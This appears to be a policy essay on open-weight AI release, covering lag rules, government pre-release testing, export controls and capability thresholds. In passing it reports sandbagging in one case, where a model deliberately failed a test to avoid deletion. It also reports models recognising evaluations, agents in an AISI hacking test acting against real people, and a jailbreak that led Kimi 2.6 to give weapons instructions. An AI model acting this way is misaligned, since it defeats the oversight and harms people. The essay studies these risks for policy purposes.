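A rule based on average ability can let through a model that leads in one dangerous field. A model trained mainly on biology could trail the frontier by two years on average but match it in virology. Developers would have to apply the rule separately to each kind of harm. Even that may be too coarse, because in AISI's results the lag in hacking depended on the length of the attack.

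The lag also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the cheaper model 71 times for the price of one run of the other. If each run independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded would be

1 − 0.98^71 ≈ 76%

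Repeated runs of one model often fail for the same reason, so the real figure would probably be lower. The advantage of repeated attempts also disappears if a failed one alerts the defender. Still, a model that is many months behind on a test with five attempts per task may be much closer to the frontier when someone can make hundreds of attempts.

Another weakness is that the first developer to publish at a new level of capability must show alone that this is safe. It has no public model to compare its own with, so it must pay for extensive tests, wait for the results and perhaps give up the release. Once the first model is public, a competitor can justify releasing an equally capable one by pointing to it. Shared evaluation methods, which the framework recommends for models level with the frontier, would spread some of the expense among developers.

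Under these tiers, a developer can also reduce its duties by delaying release. If a model matches the closed frontier today but its developer waits a year to publish the weights, closed models will have improved by then, and the same weights may qualify for the simplified evaluation. Lighter duties make sense if defences improved during that year, but they would apply even if defences had not.

The most serious problem is that a lag only postpones the danger. While the best closed models are harmless, so are the models behind them, and the rule has little downside. Once a closed model becomes dangerous, the rule will eventually allow equally dangerous open models, whether or not anyone is ready. If defenders need twelve months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and an open model with the same ability arrives after five, attackers have seven months to use it. Countermeasures against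 a new biological threat could take much longer than any lag AISI has measured.

A ceiling on danger would stop the rule from doing this. A developer could publish a model that trailed the frontier only if it was also below a stated level of danger, and that level would rise only as defences improved. The framework's red lines could serve as this ceiling. The framework also recommends judging a model's ability against society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, so the same model might be too dangerous in 2027 and acceptable in 2029. This is a sounder basis for a decision than a number of months, but it is harder to apply than a rule based on public release dates, because there is no agreed way to measure how ready a society is.

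### Scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a timetable for open releases. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, is mainly worried about competition. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The institute thinks American companies lose users partly because they publish weights irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next release.

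Leading American companies want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against threats such as the theft and copying of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

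This would fix some faults of an informal lag rule. Someone other than the developer would judge the model, defenders would know roughly when to expect it, and companies in the scheme could not wait for a competitor to publish first. But the institute wants the released models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten the companies' intellectual property. It admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow.

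A model that beats the best Chinese alternatives may well fail the first half of the rule, and would then have to qualify by trailing the closed frontier. AISI's figures suggest this leaves little room. In July 2026 the open frontier was only four to seven months behind the closed one in hacking, and the gap had been shrinking. A company could try to make a model that was ahead in general usefulness but behind in hacking, but Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to separate the two.

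The institute also argues that American models would be more secure. It cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on leading American models. Resistance to hijacking helps a hospital or bank that builds on the model, but it does little to stop an attacker who has the weights.

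A timetable could also put pressure on the evaluators. If a model failed its evaluation shortly before its release date, the company would have a strong reason to dispute the result unless it could delay the release without losing its legal protection. The evaluators would also need a standard that did not rise with every release.

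## Whether governments should test open-weight models before release

The Manhattan Institute's timetable depends on an independent evaluator that can block a release. In the summer of 2026, American companies and officials argued over whether the government should be that evaluator, and whether open-weight models should be subject to its tests at all.

Chinese models set off the dispute. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook the leading American models on a major coding leaderboard. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining advanced Nvidia chips illegally and distilling American models. Some officials considered restricting open-weight models in response.

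### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

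The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and repair them. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if a country depends on a few of them, each is a single point of failure.

This is a marginal-risk argument that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. It holds only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers from a release. It also faces the problem NTIA described in 2024, that proof of harm may arrive only after people have downloaded the weights. The signatories take no position on compulsory testing before release, so they could in principle accept it.

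Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wants testing before release to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce that risk.

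This position relies on a capability test, so testers must find a dangerous ability before an attacker does. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss shows that they can at least look in the right way, by testing a version that an attacker could make. Amodei also needs a way to pick out the "sufficiently capable" models without fully testing every one. A compute threshold, the obvious filter, would miss small models that have caught up with older large ones.

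David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from it. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this objection, though a small company with a very capable model would still have to pay for the tests. Many of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, hosting or products for open models.

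An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That requirement would limit total risk, and somebody would have to decide what level is acceptable.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its points on competition and customer control. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. Which side benefits more may differ between hacking and biology.

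Two events in 2026 support the letter's argument about hacking. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had to investigate with an open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express. The other was a US Commerce Department export order on 12 June, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A defender who relied on it lost access for almost three weeks, which could not have happened with downloaded weights.

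But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and Lbath and colleagues describe a backlog of unfixed ones. Open models may therefore leave people who depend on neglected software worse off.

Defenders also benefit from getting a model first, as Anthropic's selected partners did with Mythos Preview. Publishing weights gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, unless the developer hosts it for defenders beforehand, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The letter is right that defenders need capable models, but that does not require giving everyone the weights at once.

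The signatories also claim that openness leads to better safeguards, because more people can examine a model. Outsiders did find a fault in the open-weight model Kimi 2.6. The security company Mindgard spent a week breaking its safeguards, partly by convincing the model that it was in a test environment, and the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but told CBS News that it had received no reply. Even a quick fix would not have changed the copies people already had.

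In biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. This difference in speed is plausible, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. An open model might help researchers design the vaccine sooner, but it would do little to shorten the later stages.

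There is much less evidence that today's models give attackers the ability Amodei describes. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices on the core laboratory tasks, but it used models from mid-2025 and did not involve skilled attackers. Amodei's claim applies once models are good enough, and testing them before release is a way to find out whether they are. The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, so it gives little reason to skip such a test in biology.

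### The American programme and its exemption

The American government had already begun setting up a testing programme, but only for hacking. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the benchmark also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

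Under an executive order on AI, developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order forbids officials to treat the process as a compulsory licence.

Officials presented the resulting framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, including Chinese ones, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

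Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants other countries to build on American open models. The official, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, also warned that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His warning is a reason to keep testing voluntary and flexible, but not a reason to exclude open models from it.

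The programme uses a capability test with a threshold near the frontier. Exempting open models makes sense under this test only if they trail closed models by enough to be safe. That was already doubtful for hacking, where AISI had measured a lag of only a few months. GLM-5.3, released in August, then came close to Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had prompted Washington to speed up its plans.

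The June export order also shows why testing before release matters more for open models. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic could still switch the model off and restore it with more safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have come too late. A government that misses a danger in a hosted model can still have the model restricted after release, so it makes little sense to test hosted models and exempt open ones.

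Officials seem to have recognised the problem. At the same August meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Eight days later, *Wired* reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The change was due within months, according to iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of that report. By early December the White House had apparently not announced it. The original framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

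The administration has since turned to company promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

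The accord could lead to better tests of open models, because Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it and publish the weights of some of their models. But it creates no legal duties, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Amazon and Thinking Machines published open-weight models in 2026 but did not sign.

The government's testers are in a weak position. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI (now renamed CAISSI) has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Other agencies hold the classified hacking benchmark, so the programme does not depend entirely on CAISSI. But if neither the benchmark nor the results are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it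 was safe or because officials wanted it released.

A compulsory test would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### When the weights are published abroad

Even a good American test would miss many important models, because the most capable open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies. If the White House adopts the plan that *Wired* reported, the first open models to cross its threshold may come from developers with no duty to submit them. By mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The National Law Review.

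*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". The June order had such a chokepoint because Anthropic controlled all access to its models, whereas published weights offer no comparable one. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department's claim that giving someone access to a model counts as an export is new. The law firm King & Spalding notes that an earlier American export rule on model weights, from January 2025, excluded open-weight models entirely.

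The table shows what an American measure could achieve at each stage.

| American measure | Model made in the US, before publication | Model made abroad, before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test | Could delay or stop the release | Needs cooperation from the developer or its government | Can measure the danger and warn defenders |
| Export licence for weights | Could stop the release | Little or no effect | Cannot recall copies |
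| Limits on chip sales | No direct effect | Can slow training | Little effect on existing copies |
| Rules for businesses that use or host the model | No effect | No effect | Can reduce lawful use, but not private use |

Amodei favours limiting chip sales and acting against large-scale distillation. Chip limits are in effect a size test, since they restrict how much compute a foreign developer can use whether or not its model is dangerous. They therefore become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Amodei himself says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite limited chips.

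China's export controls would have the same limit as America's. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption follows marginal-risk reasoning, since requiring a licence for something anyone can download would protect nobody. China's main opportunity to stop a dangerous model would therefore come before the developer publishes it. A licence could serve as a test at that point if officials required evidence of what the model can do.

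Restricting only American open models could also backfire. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down their development would push universities, startups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China. This claim is well supported for ordinary models, because good Chinese substitutes already exist. It is weaker for a model more dangerous than any already public, because attackers would not yet have an equal substitute. Unlike a ban, a test can distinguish between these cases.

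Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have already taken their own precautions. This makes an agreement on common tests more plausible, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

While foreign developers can still publish equally capable models, an American test that holds back a dangerous open model only delays the public's access to one. That delay would help people repairing software more than people developing vaccines.

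## Why thresholds are hard to set in advance

Governments that test models before release and companies that write safety frameworks have to decide in advance what result would block a release. Size thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, and limits on marginal risk shift when the baseline they are measured against changes. A capability threshold avoids both problems, but setting one means guessing how well testers will be able to measure the capability, what users will later add to the model and how strong society's defences will be by then. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI has changed so fast that the field has no stable scientific consensus to draw on.

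### A test shows the least that a model can do

A model that fails a dangerous task in a test might succeed with different prompts, different tools or more attempts. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, therefore describes a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability. The paper reviews five companies' safety frameworks and finds that several treat the result as the model's full ability. None adequately allows for false negatives, which are tests that miss an ability the model has.

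Testing can easily miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who try 50 times have about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Fifty failures in a row give good evidence only that the success rate is below about 6%.

A model's capabilities can also grow after testing, as users find better prompts and tools or fine-tune it. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests when a new technique appears and strengthen the safeguards if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat the tests too, but cannot strengthen the safeguards on copies that others have already downloaded.

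Developers sometimes test models without using techniques that already exist. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). A competent attacker would routinely use both. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

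Testers also look only for dangers that somebody has named. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Anthropic's March 2025 policy mentioned highly persuasive AI as a possible danger but set no threshold for it, because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues object that a poorly understood risk should still be estimated, with wide uncertainty, rather than left out. But an estimate would not have given Anthropic a threshold, and it is hard to see what level of persuasion the company could have tested for.

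### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. These protections included filters that screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, though it had been able to conclude that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

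Anthropic's policy covered this situation by requiring the stricter protections both when a model had reached the threshold and when the company could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could therefore apply the protections without determining whether the model had reached the threshold, and could remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nine months of further testing, including a large randomised trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company still could not make a good case that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

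The same thing happened with AI research in February 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating that work but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

This kind of precaution is much harder to apply to open weights. Anthropic could release Opus 4 while unsure because it controlled the filters and could tighten or loosen them. A developer that is equally unsure about publishing a model's weights can't publish them provisionally. If it follows Anthropic's rule and treats doubt as a reason for precaution, it will withhold some harmless models for as long as the doubt lasts, which may be years.

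The people who designed the first policies, including Karnofsky, imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous.

### Tests that every model passes

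Test results are ambiguous partly because quick tests can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Failing these tests suggested that a model posed little risk, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because a novice may be unable to use the model's knowledge in a laboratory.

Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't show whether the latest one is slightly or vastly better than the last. Developers can write harder tests, but each one needs a new threshold score. A 2024 law that barred publishing models above a set score on a particular test could by now be blocking every capable model, including ones that have since proved harmless.

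Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow. Anthropic found that more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. This happened with Hong and colleagues' trial. A threshold that relied on such trials would always be based on results from an earlier generation of models.

Anthropic tried to deal with this in October 2024 by no longer naming its tests in advance. Instead, it required staff to make the case, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was well below each threshold. It also doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Both changes probably improved the tests. They also made the threshold harder for outsiders to check, because outsiders could no longer compare a model's score with a number published before the model existed.

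### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and also exploit loopholes in tests. Loopholes can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test and holds back will look less capable, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

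IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test would therefore miss most cases.

A model might recognise every evaluation and still do its best, and these figures don't show that Opus 4.6 hid any ability. But researchers have seen models deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the right answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised an evaluation. AISI's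 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening.

Worst-case fine-tuning should make sandbagging harder to sustain because it rewards a model for using whatever ability it has. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training it directly on hacking and biology tasks. Nobody knows how reliably the method works. If it fails for the developer, an attacker with better data or more time might still succeed and find an ability that the developer's tests missed.

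### When defences change

The danger a model poses depends on how well people can defend themselves as well as on the model's ability, so even a perfect measurement of ability would not be enough to determine it. Suppose a model can find and exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software. If its developer publishes the weights today, attackers can use all of them. If the developer first gives software companies private access to the model, and they repair 90% of the flaws in six months, attackers can then use only 100, even though the model would get the same score on a hacking test on both dates.

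The wait helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Lbath and colleagues found repair rates of 5–26% among outside maintainers. At those rates, 740 to 950 of the 1,000 flaws would still be open. The same threshold could therefore be too strict for software that a large company maintains and too lax for software that hardly anyone maintains.

A model can also become more dangerous without being changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods, or better tools for running a model, may call for stronger protection. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider the defences and attack methods of the next several years, not only those on the day of release.

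Anthropic has corrected one threshold for a related reason. Its 2023 policy set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require the stricter protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. The original threshold had been too low, and correcting it was easy because Anthropic still controlled its models. A developer that set a threshold too high for open weights could correct it only for later models.

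### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

The people who set a threshold can also abandon it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause training or release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this implied commitment, though Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

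Anthropic gives several reasons besides its fear of falling behind careless competitors. It could not prove that its models were dangerous, and this ambiguity had weakened its case that others should act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company also thought it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which says that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

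Karnofsky also argues that thresholds can make it harder to assess models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing, perhaps for years. If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, they would badly damage the company, with little benefit to the public in Karnofsky's view. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities.

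Any company that both sets and measures a threshold has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour, and the more it would lose by crossing the threshold, the stronger that reason is. Tests as ambiguous as those in biology leave plenty of room to do this without anyone lying.

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic was never likely to pause, but object to how it had presented the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later. But he argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and said that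 a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that people should expect a new kind of policy to change a lot. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence stating that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company can do that, so outsiders learn little from the sentence about what Anthropic will do.

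GovAI thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But it also thinks that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used the pledge's exception for careless competitors, the company would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. GovAI prefers an honest statement of what the company will do. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models.

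Anthropic had already dropped another promise. Collman and colleagues note that its 2023 policy also committed it to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that a later version left this out. Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments at other companies, often without a stated reason. They recommend public change logs, because without them outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a log, which is partly why its critics could be so specific.

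A promise not to publish weights should be easier to keep than a promise to pause training, because the company can keep training and selling its models. But breaking it does more lasting damage. A company that resumes training too early can stop again, but one that abandons its threshold and publishes the weights cannot recall them.

### A worked example of waiting

When a threshold doesn't settle whether to publish a model, the developer has to decide whether more testing is worth the delay. Suppose, for example, that publishing a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month for 24 months. If the model is dangerous, publishing it also causes 100 units of harm. A test takes three months, catches 80% of dangerous models and never blocks a safe one.

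Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth

24 − 100p

Testing first leaves 21 months of benefit. The developer withholds the model if the test catches a danger, which happens with probability 0.8p, and publishes it otherwise. With probability 0.2p the model is dangerous and the test misses it. Testing first is therefore worth

21 × (1 − 0.8p) − 100 × 0.2p = 21 − 36.8p

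| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| 5% | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| 30% | −6.0 | 10.0 |

The two choices are equally good when p is about 4.7%. Below that, the developer loses more from the delay than it gains from the chance of catching a dangerous model. At 5% the test is barely worth the wait, and at 10% it is clearly worth it.

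The best choice depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, testing beats immediate publication whenever p is above about 0.4%. But even a clean test may then not justify publication. With p at 10%, a clean test lowers the chance of danger to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. The expected harm is still about 21.7 units, slightly more than the 21 units of remaining benefit, so the developer should keep the weights private.

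Real tests also produce false alarms, which the example leaves out. If the test wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, the value of testing falls by about 2 units. At a 5% chance of danger, testing is then worth 17.2, and publishing now becomes the better choice. At a 10% chance of danger, testing is worth 15.4, which is still better than the 14 from publishing now. A test can also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's was, and the example doesn't include that outcome.

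The calculation's biggest simplification is that it treats p and the 80% as known. No developer can confidently say that its model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or that its tests catch 80% of dangers. The 80% may also fall over time as users find new ways to improve the model. The calculation is more useful for showing how sure a developer would have to be than for producing an answer.

If a competitor publishes a similar model during the three months, users lose less from the delay, but the delay also prevents less harm. If defenders use the time to repair software, the model can do less harm.

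Testing also has risks, which the example treats as zero. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October. A three-month test can therefore take longer than planned, and a careless test can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

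### What could make thresholds work better

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to cope with these difficulties. Each needs something that is at present in short supply.

| Remedy | What it needs in order to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Measurable conditions, an achievable response and somebody outside the company to enforce it | The company changes the commitment or interprets doubtful results in its favour |
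| Safety margins | An estimate of how much users can improve a model after release | Too small a margin misses dangers, and too large a one blocks harmless models |
| Lines that regulators can revise | Expert staff, access to test results and power to act quickly | The revision comes after the weights are public |
| Leading indicators | A measurable sign that appears well before the danger, and a response agreed in advance | The warning is ambiguous or the government reacts too slowly |
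| Staged access | Secure weights, effective monitoring and a real willingness to stop | The weights leak, or each step becomes automatic |

An if-then commitment pairs a sign of danger with a required precaution. Stelling and colleagues say a company should choose measurable indicators of risk and control, and pause if it reaches the risk indicator without meeting the control indicator. The median company scored 18% on their criteria, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company that had adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies' choices rather than missing science.

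Such commitments can still change behaviour. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters, and Karnofsky thinks commitments work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. By that standard, "if the model crosses this line, we will not publish the weights" is a good commitment, because a company can always carry it out. A government could make the commitment harder to abandon by writing it into law.

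Safety margins deal with the lower-bound problem by placing the line below the level that would be dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its margin so that a test should trigger a warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase in scale away. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates.

Open weights need a wider margin than hosted models, because nobody can revisit the decision after publication. A margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute would cover most of the individual improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, but not the largest. It also would not cover an attacker who runs the model with 100 times the usual compute, which is worth about a 25-fold increase in training compute by Ord's rule of thumb. A margin wide enough for several years of such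 gains could block the publication of most useful models.

A regulator can change a threshold when defences or tests change, and has less commercial interest in the result than a developer. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept, because the decision involves weighing harms against benefits. They suggest starting with a limit on acceptable risk, tracing the steps by which a model could cause harm, and working out what level of capability would push the risk above that limit. American aviation rules set this kind of limit on failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely, which should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

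Under this approach, the capability threshold could change while the limit on harm stayed fixed. For example, if hospitals and power companies became much harder to hack, the regulator could allow developers to publish more capable models. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for regulators to rely on this calculation alone. Regulators also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Acting too late is worse for open-weight models, because a stricter threshold doesn't affect models that are already public.

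Leading indicators are meant to give the regulator time. Under the monitoring programme that NTIA proposed, a dangerous ability in closed models would warn of the same ability in future open models. Judging by AISI's figures, the warning for hacking would probably come four to seven months ahead. A government that started drafting its response only then would probably be too late, so it would have to agree beforehand what each indicator will trigger. The indicators are harder to interpret in biology, because the leading closed models are themselves in the zone of ambiguity.

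Staged access makes the decision smaller. In the worked example, suppose the developer hosts the model during the three-month test, which gives 70% of the benefit of open weights and, thanks to its safeguards, does no harm. If the test finds a danger, the developer goes on hosting the model instead of withdrawing it. The plan is then worth

2.1 + 21 × (1 − 0.8p) + 14.7 × 0.8p − 100 × 0.2p = 23.1 − 25.04p

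At a 5% chance of danger, hosting the model during testing comes to 21.8, compared with 19 for publishing at once and 19.2 for testing without hosting. It beats immediate publication whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.2%. This advantage depends on the safeguards working and on hosting being nearly as useful as open weights. It isn't nearly as useful for people who must keep their data on their own machines or study the model's internal workings.

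Releasing a model in stages also gives the developer information that no test can supply, such as how real users try to misuse it. But the developer needs to keep the weights secure, because a leak would take the model straight to the last stage, as happened with Stable Diffusion. The developer also needs to say what evidence it would require before moving to each new stage. Otherwise, commercial pressure can push the release through every stage regardless of the evidence, and the last stage is irreversible.
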